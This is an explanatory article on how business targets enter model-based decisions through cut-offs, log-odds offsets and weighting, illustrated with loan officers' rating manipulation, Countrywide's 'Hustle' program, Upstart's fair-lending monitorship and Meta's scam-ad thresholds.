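# How business targets are built into adjustments of a model's outputs

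## Estimates, decisions and the places where a target can enter

Banks, card issuers, advertising platforms and chatbot developers rely on predictive models, programs that learn from past cases to estimate something about a new one. A lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and a card issuer's model estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent. The organisation acts on these estimates, but it also has business targets, which are goals for growth, revenue, cost or the number of users who return the next day. These targets describe what the organisation wants, whereas the model estimates what is true or what will happen.

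Organisations often adjust a model's output, or the rule applied to it, until the results meet a business target. Some of these adjustments are ordinary management, but others leave a false number in the records that people who had no part in the choice later rely on. Documented cases come from lending, house buying, fraud detection, advertising, recommender feeds and chatbots, and the evidence for them ranges from court findings to leaked documents and untested allegations. A single loan application can illustrate most of the ways these adjustments work.

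### Estimates and decision rules

An estimate is a model's output on a question of fact, such as a 7% chance that a borrower will default. A decision rule turns the estimate into an action, for example "refuse the loan if the chance of default is 7% or more". The 7% in that rule is the threshold, or cut-off, at which the action changes. An error in either the estimate or the rule can lose a bank money even if the other is sound, for example if the bank sets its cut-off carelessly or its estimates are half the true risk.

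A single loan cannot show that a 10% estimate of default risk is wrong, because the borrower either defaults or does not, but a group of loans can. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, call scores calibrated when each score equals the probability of the outcome among the cases that receive it. About 10% of the borrowers given a 10% score should therefore default. Van Calster, McLernon, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The first only compares the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events. The second also tests whether the predictions are too spread out, with high risks overstated and low risks understated, or not spread out enough.

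A model can rank borrowers correctly by risk and still be poorly calibrated, for example if it estimates every borrower's risk at half its true value. *Perioperative risk scores*, a review of models that predict complications of surgery, likewise explains that a model may separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones well and still misstate each patient's risk.

### Where a cut-off comes from

A lender needs a reason to refuse at 7% rather than at 5% or 20%. The standard way to choose the cutoff starts from the costs of the two possible mistakes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out this method for machine learning.

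Let p be the probability of the event, here default. Let a be the cost of acting wrongly, which for the lender means refusing someone who would have repaid. Let m be the cost of failing to act, which means lending to someone who defaults. Refusal is a mistake only if the borrower would have repaid, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Lending is a mistake only if the borrower defaults, so its expected cost is p × m. Refusal is at least as cheap when

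(1 − p) × a ≤ p × m

and dividing both sides by (1 − p) × m gives

p / (1 − p) ≥ a / m.

The left side is the odds of default; a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The lender should therefore act once the odds of default reach a / m, the cost of acting wrongly divided by the cost of failing to act. As a probability, the cut-off is a / (a + m). If losing a good customer costs the lender 7 and a default costs it 93, the cut-off is 7%.

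Both costs are differences between the wrong action and the right one in the same circumstances. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that only these differences affect the decision. They are easy to get wrong, as Elkan found in a public German credit dataset. Its cost table listed 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for approving a bad one and 0 for correct decisions. Refusing an applicant has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so the table mixes forgone profit with actual losses. The mistake doesn't change the cut-off, which is a one-in-six chance that the customer is bad. But if the bank also recorded a profit of 1 for each good loan, while keeping the cost of 1 for each good customer refused, it would count the same money twice and the cut-off would rise to two in seven. A growth target is usually counted in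 the same way as the profit forgone by refusing good customers, as a missed opportunity.

Elkan's example of a card payment shows how far a cut-off can move while the estimate stays the same. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the issuer $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the issuer should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, but a $1,000 payment at just under 4%, even though the larger payment is then very probably legitimate.

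In medicine, *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives the same formula for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat associated with stroke. As the assumed probability of stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best cut-off falls from 38.1% to 21.8%. Doctors have had the formula since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer derived it, but according to *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), they have mostly not used it. A common recommendation is to treat when the estimate exceeds one half, which is appropriate when the two mistakes are equally harmful and the model is correctly specified.

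All of this assumes that the scores are calibrated. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that users of a calibrated score know how to move the cut-off when costs change or when the event becomes more or less common. With an uncalibrated score, they have to find a new cut-off by trial and error.

### Four places for a target

The most direct place for a target to enter is the threshold. A lender that wants more loans can raise its cut-off from a 7% to a 10% risk of default and leave the estimates alone. Every cut-off implies a ratio of costs. At 7%, the lender acts as though a default were about 13 times as costly as a lost good customer, and at 10%, 9 times. A colleague can then question whether 9 is right. A threshold can also come from a budget instead of a judgment about costs, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes.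 If staff can review 200 cases a day, the cut-off falls wherever the 200th case lies.

An offset is an amount that someone adds to or subtracts from the model's estimate before it reaches the decision rule. Subtracting three percentage points from a 2% risk would give a negative probability, so practitioners usually apply the offset to the logarithm of the odds, the log-odds. Adding a constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and the result always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (2021) analyses a legitimate use of the method, in which one constant shifts every prediction so that they add up to a total already known from other evidence. The same calculation works if the total is one that the sales department hopes for.

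Many systems combine several predictions into one score by multiplying each prediction by a weight and adding the results. A target can enter through the weights. Suppose a feed has two posts to rank. Post A has a 20% chance of drawing a comment and a 60% chance that the reader will call it worthwhile afterwards; for post B both chances are 30%. With equal weights A scores 0.8 and B 0.6, so A goes on top. If the company wants more comments and multiplies the comment prediction by five, A scores 1.6 and B 1.8, so B goes on top, although all four predictions are as accurate as before. Calibration cannot test the score, because the score is not an estimate of anything. This becomes a problem when the company presents the score as an estimate, under a name such as "relevance" or "quality".

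A target can also enter through the training objective, before there is any estimate to adjust. Training penalises a model for its errors, and the people who run it can penalise some errors more heavily than others. Caplin and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which were labelled as pneumonia. They gave pneumonia cases a weight β and all other cases a weight 1 − β. With equal weights, the scores were calibrated. At β = 0.9 they were too high, and at 0.99 much too high. The reported odds were close to the true odds multiplied by β / (1 − β), so at β = 0.99 a true risk of 2% would become a score of about 67%.

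Caplin and colleagues, who knew β, undid this by inverting the formula, and the corrected scores lined up with the observed rates of pneumonia. Without β, a reader has only the 67%. Even knowing the weight may not be enough. In theory, a weight of w on the positive cases shifts the log-odds by ln w, but a model does not always learn the full shift. *Odds-Shift Slippage in One-vs-Rest Rankers* (2026) calls the gap between the intended and learned shifts slippage. When the gap is large, the textbook correction overshoots. Elkan had already argued that changing the mix of training examples has little effect on standard decision trees, and recommended training on the data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards, at the decision. That advice is harder to follow for a chatbot, because a reward for pleasing users shapes the text of its answers and there is no separate probability to read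 off.

### One borrower, two routes to approval

Suppose a model correctly estimates that an applicant has a 10% risk of default. The lender's rule sets a cut-off of 7%, so she doesn't qualify, but the lender wants to make more loans this quarter.

The lender could multiply every applicant's odds of default by two thirds. Hers are 1 to 9, or 0.111. Two thirds of that is 0.074, which converts back to a probability of 0.074 / 1.074, or 6.9%. The system records 6.9%, which is below 7%, and approves the loan. The lender has applied an offset of about −0.41 on the log-odds scale.

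It could instead leave her estimate at 10% and raise the cut-off. The matching cut-off is found by applying the offset's multiplication in reverse to the old cut-off. A probability of 7% is odds of 0.0753, and one and a half times that is 0.1129, which is a probability of 10.1%. She passes again, and the two methods accept and refuse exactly the same applicants. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes the general result that adjusting the log-odds is equivalent to adjusting the threshold when there are only two possible outcomes.

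The lender could also have reached the same result in training. With a weight of 0.4 on defaults and 0.6 on repayments, the formula of Caplin and colleagues turns a true default risk of 10% into an estimate of 6.9%. The 10% figure would then not appear anywhere in the files.

Moving the estimate leads to the same loan decision as moving the cut-off, but it misleads everyone who later relies on the estimate. If the lender approves a thousand borrowers like this one, its records will show 69 expected defaults, but about 100 will occur. The finance department will set aside too little money, and an investor who buys the loans will pay too much for them. An insurer that declines any loan with a risk above 8% will accept this one, taking on risk for a growth plan it never agreed to. If the lender had moved the cut-off instead, all three would have seen the 10% estimate and could have decided for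 themselves how to respond.

Even inside the lender, offsetting the estimate is equivalent to moving the cut-off only if the decision is yes-or-no with one cut-off and the offset is the same for everybody. If the interest rate also depends on the estimate, the offset gives the borrower a cheaper loan as well as an approval, while moving the cut-off gives only the approval. If the lender lowers the estimated odds in only one region, it would need a separate cut-off for that region to get the same result, and a colleague or a regulator is likely to ask about a separate cut-off.

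### Rudner and Jeffrey

Philosophers of science argued in the 1950s over whether anyone can separate estimates from decisions in this way. Richard Rudner held in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Since evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The same test results might justify passing a batch of roller-skate ball bearings but not a batch of polio vaccine.

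Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of vaccine contains no active polio virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so no single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" can serve both. Applying the strictest standard throughout would give the wrong answer for every less demanding use. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist give both of them the same probability and let each decide based on what is at stake. The insurer in the loan example is like the veterinarian, except that the number it receives already reflects the lender's stakes.

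Rudner anticipated this reply. To determine that a hypothesis has probability p, he wrote, is "nothing more than the acceptance by the scientist" of another hypothesis, namely that the probability is p. The scientist therefore still makes a value judgement, but at an earlier step. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He also counted the objection among the strongest against his own view and allowed that such difficulties might defeat it, though he did not think they could save Rudner's. His answer leaves rather unclear what a scientist is doing when she writes down a probability.

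Later work has mostly supported Rudner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes Heather Douglas's 2000 study of experiments on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Experts disagreed over which tissue samples were cancerous, and the choice between a cautious and a relaxed classification, made long before anyone computed a probability, had consequences for public safety. The encyclopedia concludes that no neat division of the kind Jeffrey wanted will work outside a narrow area of statistics, and perhaps not even there. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise governments. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the point to machine learning, because anyone who concludes from a set of test scores that people's life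 outcomes are hard or easy to predict risks a harmful error either way.

The same observation applies to a default model. Someone decided how many missed payments make a default, which years of data to use and when the model was good enough to stop work. These choices involve values and affect the estimate, but they do not justify recording 6.9% for a borrower whom the lender believes to be a 10% risk. In Rudner's argument, values determine how much evidence is enough, not what the evidence supports. A lender can also wait and count the defaults, which the physician with a single batch of vaccine could not do. Two teams that define default differently will produce different numbers, and each set can be calibrated to its own definition. If the lender scales its numbers down to increase lending, they will not match the observed default rate, even under the definition used to train the model.

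### Legitimate and silent adjustments

One good reason for an adjustment is a cost that the organisation is prepared to state, and such a cost belongs in the decision rule. The lender in the example may value growth. Suppose it decides that each new loan, good or bad, is worth an extra 3.1 on the scale where a good loan earns 7 and a default loses 93. Turning away a good customer then costs 10.1, a default costs a net 89.9, and the formula gives a cut-off of 10.1%. The growth target now has a stated value, so the lender's directors can argue about whether 3.1 is too much.

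A known error in the model is another good reason for an adjustment, and in this case the estimate is the right thing to change. *Postoperative mortality risk assessment in colorectal cancer* reports a model that predicted an average 2.2% risk of death within 30 days of surgery, when 1.6% of the patients in the validation group had died. The researchers lowered the model's intercept, the constant term in its log-odds, by 0.32. That multiplies everyone's odds by about 0.73, close to the lender's factor of two thirds. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, on models for stroke patients, describes the procedure, which keeps the original prediction fixed, fits a single free constant to the observed outcomes, and adds it to every patient's log-odds. The lender's adjustment used the same arithmetic but took its constant from a sales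 plan. A single constant corrects only the average, though, and the corrected surgery model still overstated some of the mid-range risks and understated the highest.

Corrections of this kind can be made before outcomes are known. Elkan proves how to correct a model trained on a population where the event is more or less common than in the one where it will be used. If a bank trains a model on a sample in which half the borrowers defaulted, then uses it where 5% default, it should divide the model's predicted odds of default by 19. This assumes that defaulters have the same characteristics in both populations, and that repayers do too.

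Sincere reasons for adjusting a model's output can be hard to tell from convenient ones. A lender may sincerely believe that its model overstates risk because the economy has improved, but reach that belief in the last week of a quarter with a sales target unmet. The lender can later check the belief against defaults, but only if someone recorded the size of the adjustment and the reason for it at the time. Some industries have rules for such records.

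An overlay is any adjustment made on top of a model's output, whatever the reason. It is silent when the people who rely on the output have not been told about it and cannot see it in the output. For example, an estimate lowered from 10% to 6.9% looks the same as one that was 6.9% from the start. Even a good correction can cause errors if it is silent. An analyst who did not know that the surgery model's 1.6% already included the correction might apply it again and report 1.2%. A moved cut-off is easier to find because anyone with access to the estimates and the decisions can see where approvals stop, although a refused applicant usually has access to neither.

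Checking how well a model ranks its cases will not reveal a constant offset. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) shows, for a correction of the same form, that adding one constant to all the log-odds preserves their order, so measures that depend only on order don't change. Statistical tests for a hidden offset have to compare the estimates with actual outcomes, which can take years for loans because borrowers may not default until long after they borrow.

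## Lending: moving the approval cut-off to reach a volume goal

A manager with a volume goal for the quarter can loosen the approval process and see the benefit at once, while the defaults appear in a later year's accounts because loans take a long time to go bad.

### From application to loan

The applicant or an employee enters details such as income, rent and existing debts. A model turns these into a score, either an estimate of default risk or a rating that represents one, and a decision rule compares the score with a cut-off. At some lenders, an employee can approve an applicant whom the rule refused. Staff then check the documents and pay out the money, and the lender keeps or sells the loan.

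A volume goal can affect every one of these steps. An employee who needs one more loan this week can leave a debt off the form, and the model's estimate will then be accurate only for a borrower without that debt. The lender can apply an offset to the score or raise the cut-off. A branch manager can approve refused applicants one at a time, each for a plausible reason, which is partly why supervisors have asked banks to track overrides. The lender can also drop the checks that would have stopped a loan before payout. Raising the cut-off is the most open change, because it alters a written policy, but its cost is still easy to miss.

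### The average loan and the added loan

Suppose a lender has 6,000 applicants in six bands of 1,000, with default risks of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12%, and its estimates are calibrated. Every loan is for 100. A good loan earns 7 and a bad one loses the whole 100, a slightly harsher loss than the 93 in the earlier example. On a loan with default risk p, the lender expects to earn

7 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 7 − 107p

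which is zero when p is 7/107, or about 6.5%. The table shows the expected profit on a loan in each band, and the results for the whole portfolio if the lender approves that band and all the safer ones.

| Default risk of the band | Expected profit per loan in the band | Loans in the portfolio | Average default rate | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.86 | 1,000 | 2% | 4,860 |
| 4% | 2.72 | 2,000 | 3% | 7,580 |
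| 6% | 0.58 | 3,000 | 4% | 8,160 |
| 8% | −1.56 | 4,000 | 5% | 6,600 |
| 10% | −3.70 | 5,000 | 6% | 2,900 |
| 12% | −5.84 | 6,000 | 7% | −2,940 |

The lender earns the most from these applicants by accepting default risks of up to 6%. Raising the limit to 8% increases volume by a third and raises the average default rate only from 4% to 5%. But each added loan loses 1.56 on average, so total profit falls by about a fifth.

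Whether to add a band depends on the default rate in that band, because the lender would have made the 3,000 safer loans anyway. Averaging the band with those loans makes it look much better than it is. A director who sees only the portfolio figures could easily approve of the change, since the portfolio's 5% default rate is below the 6.5% break-even point. By that comparison the lender could add the 10% band as well, since the average would still be only 6%.

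The delay before loans default makes this worse. If the lender reports its results after all 120 of the older loans' defaults have occurred but before any new loans have had time to default, it will show 120 defaults among 4,000 loans, or 3%. The average default rate therefore appears to improve just after the lender has started making bad loans. Reporting the loans between the old and new cut-offs separately would avoid the dilution, but the lender would still have to wait for the defaults.

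### Loan officers who tried again

Management's own volume targets can also undo its decision to keep or tighten the cut-off. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using an external credit score, personal details, any history with the bank, and the applicant's income, costs, assets and debts. Its system automatically refused anyone rated worse than the cut-off, and loan officers could not override a refusal.

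The officers could, however, change the inputs and ask for a new rating. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, but a little-used risk management system archived all of them. The officers generally did not know about this archive. Berg and colleagues obtained its records.

The officers earned a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether borrowers repaid. Because a default cost the officer nothing, an officer who applied the cost-based cut-off formula to their own pay would approve every applicant. The main deterrent to false entries was a random check of documents afterwards.

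On 1 January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened its cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' volume targets unchanged. Officers had scored applications first rated 12 an average of 1.93 times when that rating passed, and this rose to 2.76 times once it failed. For applications first rated 15, which went from just outside the limit to well outside it, the average fell from 3.23 to 2.73. The number of attempts hardly changed for applicants rated 10 or better, whom the bank accepted in both periods.

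In May 2009, a loan officer made five attempts at one €4,000 application in 13 minutes. The officer first entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, which gave a rating of 12, one notch too weak for approval. Raising the income to €1,950 did not change the rating, but entering debts of €10,000 brought it to 11. The officer then rejected the application by hand, tried debts of €19,000, got a 12 again, went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

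About 16% of the applications that failed on the first attempt had passed by the last. Across everyone who failed at first, the average estimated risk of default fell from 5.4% to 4.8%. This reduction has much the same effect as an offset, except that it came from changes to the inputs and varied between borrowers.

Some of the officers' changes must have been honest corrections of typing errors, so Berg and colleagues looked at who defaulted within 12 months. Before the cut-off moved, loans that ended exactly at the cut-off rating of 14 had a default rate of 7.1% if the officer had used one or two attempts and 12.2% if the officer had used more. For loans exactly at the new cut-off of 11, the rates were 7.8% and 10.1%. The applicant's first rating helped predict default, but the improvement between the first and last ratings did not. Default was also more common when the officer had made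 the attempts quickly or had lowered the debts and costs entered for the applicant, since it is easier to leave those out than to invent income.

Another possible explanation is that people with complicated finances need more attempts and are also worse risks. In that case the gap should appear all along the scale, but it was statistically significant only at the cut-off. The study is observational, but that pattern is hard to explain without manipulation. The study is also a real example of the averaging problem, because 2.5% of all the bank's loans defaulted within a year, far below the rate among loans at the cut-off. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the volume incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It also reports that low-performing officers manipulated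 more towards the end of the year.

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) provides more direct evidence on the effect of pay. In a controlled experiment inside a company, loan officers moved from a fixed salary to volume-based pay. Originations rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%. The increases in originations and default rates are close to those in the worked example, where volume rises by 33% and the default rate by 25%. If the loans that officers would have made anyway defaulted at the old rate, the additional loans must have defaulted at roughly 2.2 times that rate.

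### Countrywide's High Speed Swim Lane

The American mortgage lender Countrywide, which later became part of Bank of America, went further and removed checks on the information going into its automated system. After the market for subprime (higher-risk) mortgages collapsed in 2007, Countrywide converted its subprime division to making prime loans to sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In August 2007 the division introduced a faster process called the High Speed Swim Lane, which the government's lawyers also called the "Hustle".

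In *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans, Inc.* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit distinguished this change in how staff processed applications from the criteria for approving a loan. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York's *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (2015), one party's account of the trial evidence, describes the change more fully. Under the older process, a clerk entered the borrower's details, and if the system returned "Accept", a trained underwriter checked the entries and any conditions on the loan. Under the new process, the clerk checked her own entries and could approve the loan for closing.

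Each clerk had a goal of thirty loans a month and could earn bonuses for meeting targets, and the division suspended the pay penalty for poor-quality work. According to the brief, the chief credit officer wrote in late 2007 that he had asked the quality teams to help develop corrective measures. The division's president replied that if the division missed its budgeted volumes, "we will not have to worry about QC and QA" (quality control and quality assurance). As at the European bank, the people whose pay depended on an approval controlled the information the system used to make it.

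A jury found Countrywide, Bank of America and the division's chief operating officer liable for fraud in October 2013, and the court imposed penalties of $1.27 billion on the banks and $1 million on the executive. The trial judge, Jed Rakoff (2015), reviewed the evidence in *United States of America ex rel. Edward O'Donnell v. Countrywide Financial Corporation* when he refused to set the verdict aside. Internal reviewers had rated 41% of the loans in the pilot "high risk", meaning that they had serious problems that could make them ineligible for sale. After the full launch the share exceeded 80%, and staff corrected only 5% of the errors before paying out the loans. The government's experts judged 42.8% of the program's loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to be materially defective. Defective loans fell short of the promised standard, but many of the borrowers may have repaid them.

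The defendants answered that the early reviews measured procedural slips and had little to do with the quality of the loans. They also argued that the two buyers may have known that other lenders' loans were similarly defective, and that the contracts already required Countrywide to buy back faulty loans. Rakoff rejected these arguments, pointing out that the later audits, which the defendants preferred, found about 30% of the division's loans in early 2008 ineligible for sale, though that figure included some loans from outside the program.

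The trial court also excluded evidence that Countrywide's other loans were just as bad. This comparison would help show how much of the damage the rush for volume caused, whatever its relevance to fraud. The U.S. Attorney for the Southern District of New York cited initial results from Countrywide's corporate quality control audits, in which the division's defect rate was more than twice that of other Countrywide divisions. An internal review also identified the program's practices as the root cause of the decline. This is reasonable evidence that the process did harm, but weaker than a comparison of similar borrowers would have been.

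In May 2016 the appeals court reversed the verdict and ordered judgment for the defendants. It compared the case to a company that signs a five-year contract to supply widgets and promises that each delivery will meet a specification. The company means to keep the promise when it signs, but its production later goes wrong and it knowingly ships substandard widgets without saying so. The court concluded that this is a breach of contract, even if an intentional one. To prove fraud through a contractual promise, the government had to show that the promisor never intended to keep it.

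The only statements about loan quality in the Countrywide case were in Countrywide's contracts with the two buyers, and the government did not claim that anyone had fraudulent intent when negotiating or signing them. It also offered no evidence that the three executives it accused had taken part in the contracts or discussed the loans with the buyers. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit never decided whether the loans were good, because the rules for such appeals required it to read the evidence in the government's favour. The defendants are not liable for fraud, but the trial exhibits remain useful evidence of how volume targets worked inside the division.

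The ruling left the buyers in much the same position as the insurer in the earlier loan example. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought too many loans to examine each one, so they relied on Countrywide's promise that the loans were of "investment quality". Countrywide kept the same label on the loans even though an employee there could see that the reviews were getting worse.

### The case for approving more borrowers

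Lenders can reasonably answer some of this criticism by saying that the cut-off is theirs to set. The European bank moved its cut-off to preserve the risk profile of its loans, and another bank could reasonably move in the opposite direction. In the worked example, approving the 8% band makes sense if each new customer brings in at least 1.56 of later business. A lender may also want to learn how such people repay, because it gets no repayment records from applicants it refuses. It can act on either reason without changing an estimate or a borrower's debts.

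The lender can also raise the price. At a default risk of 8%, it breaks even if a good loan earns 8.7 instead of 7, provided the higher price does not cause more defaults or drive away the safer borrowers in the band.

Wider approval can also help people who are refused credit under cautious models. Upstart (2021), an American company whose lending platform uses machine learning and data such as borrowers' education, made this argument in a submission to US regulators. It wrote that four in five Americans who had taken out a loan had never defaulted, yet fewer than half of Americans had access to prime credit. Those figures do not show that the refusals were mistakes, because a lender can lose money on a group even when most of its members repay. In the 8% band, for example, 92 of every 100 borrowers repay, but the lender still loses money at the original price.

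Upstart's stronger argument is that a more accurate model can find good borrowers whom traditional scores miss. Suppose that half the people in the 8% band have a 4% risk and the other half 12%. The old estimate of 8% was calibrated for the group as a whole, but a model that could tell the halves apart would let the lender approve 500 more people with the cut-off still at 6%. At an expected profit of 2.72 each, they would raise total profit by 1,360. The other 500 people would be further from approval than before, because their estimated risk would rise from 8% to 12%.

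### Upstart and the price of smaller disparities

Upstart's model led to an unusually open dispute about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for another goal. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that using educational data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges and of institutions serving Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, but then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

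In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), Relman Colfax divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and treated a ratio below 0.90 as a gap large enough to investigate. If a lender approved 50% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.88. Relman Colfax found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants compared with non-Hispanic white applicants. In data from the third quarter of 2021, the ratio was below 0.90 both with and without Upstart's "overlays and adjustments" to its model, so these could not have been the only cause.

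The monitor found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race, and it drew no conclusion about whether Upstart had broken the law. Quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says its improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called the disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". It described its model as one of the fairest and most inclusive on the market.

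Under US fair-lending law, a lender whose model disadvantages a protected group can defend the model by showing that it serves a legitimate business need. The lender may still have to adopt an alternative that meets the need with less harm to the group. The monitor assumed that Upstart's business need was to predict defaults and early repayments accurately. Upstart combines these predictions to estimate the cash a loan will bring in. The monitor found an alternative model that had smaller disparities and would probably have been viable, but Upstart updated its own model before the monitor finished its analysis. The monitor therefore recommended a method for judging later models.

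The monitor and Upstart could not agree on when an alternative model is accurate enough. Suppose the existing model scores 80 on some measure of accuracy, but normal uncertainty puts its likely score in use between 78 and 82. An alternative scores 79 and has smaller disparities. The monitor would presume that the alternative meets the business need because 79 is within that range. Upstart objected that this method would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models.

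If two models' scores differ by less than the measurement uncertainty, a lender that insists on the higher score may be choosing on noise and keeping the larger disparity without gaining any accuracy. But a lender that accepts a slightly lower score at every update, and compares each new model only with the previous one, could lose a good deal of accuracy over several years. Comparing every new model with the same baseline would limit that loss.

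Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, records that Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations but rejected this one. Upstart's technical arguments did not persuade the monitor. It warned that if an alternative must exactly match the existing model's score, lenders "may rarely if ever" adopt less discriminatory models, but it accepted that a court might require equal measured performance. According to a joint statement published by Upstart, the company offered its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the disparities, but the monitor did not validate that claim. The monitorship ended in March 2024 with the disagreement unresolved.

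## Fraud detection: thresholds set by revenue limits and staff numbers

A lender with a volume goal gains business by acting on its risk estimates less strictly. Fraud teams face a similar temptation, because a platform that bans an advertiser immediately loses that advertiser's spending, and a bank that investigates a suspicious transfer uses up an employee's time. Managers can limit these losses in advance by capping the revenue that a team may lose or the number of cases it may open. The team then sets its threshold to stay within the cap, whatever risk of fraud the model estimates.

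### From a fraud score to a ban

The lender's rule had one cut-off, but a fraud rule often has several. The system might automatically block the cases with the highest scores, restrict the next group or send them to a human reviewer, and do nothing about the rest.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses a rule of this kind for advertisers. The evidence is internal documents that Reuters described in late 2025, in stories reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. One document from December 2024 estimated that Meta's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

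Before advertisers bid in an auction for space on Meta's platforms, Meta's systems estimate the chance that each one is committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%. Since 2024 it has charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win an auction, a measure it calls a "penalty bid".

Suppose a thousand views normally cost $10 and the penalty raises the price to $13. A scammer who earns $12 from those views will drop out, but one who earns $20 will stay and pay Meta an extra $3. The penalty therefore removes the least profitable scams, which are not necessarily the most harmful ones. The documents show that Meta expected to sell fewer scam ads but earn more from each, which would offset some of the lost revenue.

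Stone said the purpose was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If revenue did fall, the penalty was not a net source of income. The drop in reports is weaker evidence that scams declined, because users who get no response may stop reporting. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* questioned how much to celebrate the drop when Meta was failing to act on so many valid reports.

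### What a 95% threshold implies

If Meta had chosen its threshold from costs alone, the formula a / (a + m) would reveal the costs it had in mind. Here a is the cost of banning an honest advertiser and m is the cost of leaving a fraudster in place. A cut-off of 0.95 means that

a / m = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

so Meta would be treating one wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as one missed fraudster. Take 1,000 advertisers with a calibrated score of 90%. About 900 are fraudsters and 100 are honest, and Meta's rule bans none of them. At a ratio of 19, banning them all would cost 1,900 on a scale where leaving them all in place costs 900.

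The figure of 19 is based on the assumption that the only alternative to a ban is doing nothing. But a penalty bid might, for example, prevent half the harm a fraudster does and harm an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban. Moving from a penalty to a ban would then prevent a further 0.5m of harm if the advertiser is a fraudster, and add 0.9a if it is honest. A 95% threshold would mean that 0.9a / 0.5m = 19, which makes a wrongful ban about 11 times as bad as a missed fraudster. The documents don't give the penalty's true effects, so neither ratio necessarily reflects Meta's actual view.

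The calculation also depends on the model's calibration and the definition of fraud. If only 80% of the advertisers who score 95% are fraudsters, the ratio at the threshold is 4. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% broke the company's rules. According to a Meta presentation, the others "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

A high ratio is defensible, because a mistaken ban could lose a small business that depends on Facebook ads most of its customers, while a fraudster who escapes today may be caught next week. It is harder to decide whose losses to count. Users bear most of the cost of a missed fraudster, while Meta collects the fraudster's advertising fees. In one internal document, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. In another, it estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion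 every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any regulatory settlement. If Meta counted only its fines and fees, m could be negative and the formula would never lead to a ban. Meta clearly does not go that far, since Stone said it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. He also denied that Meta's policy was to act only when regulators forced it to.

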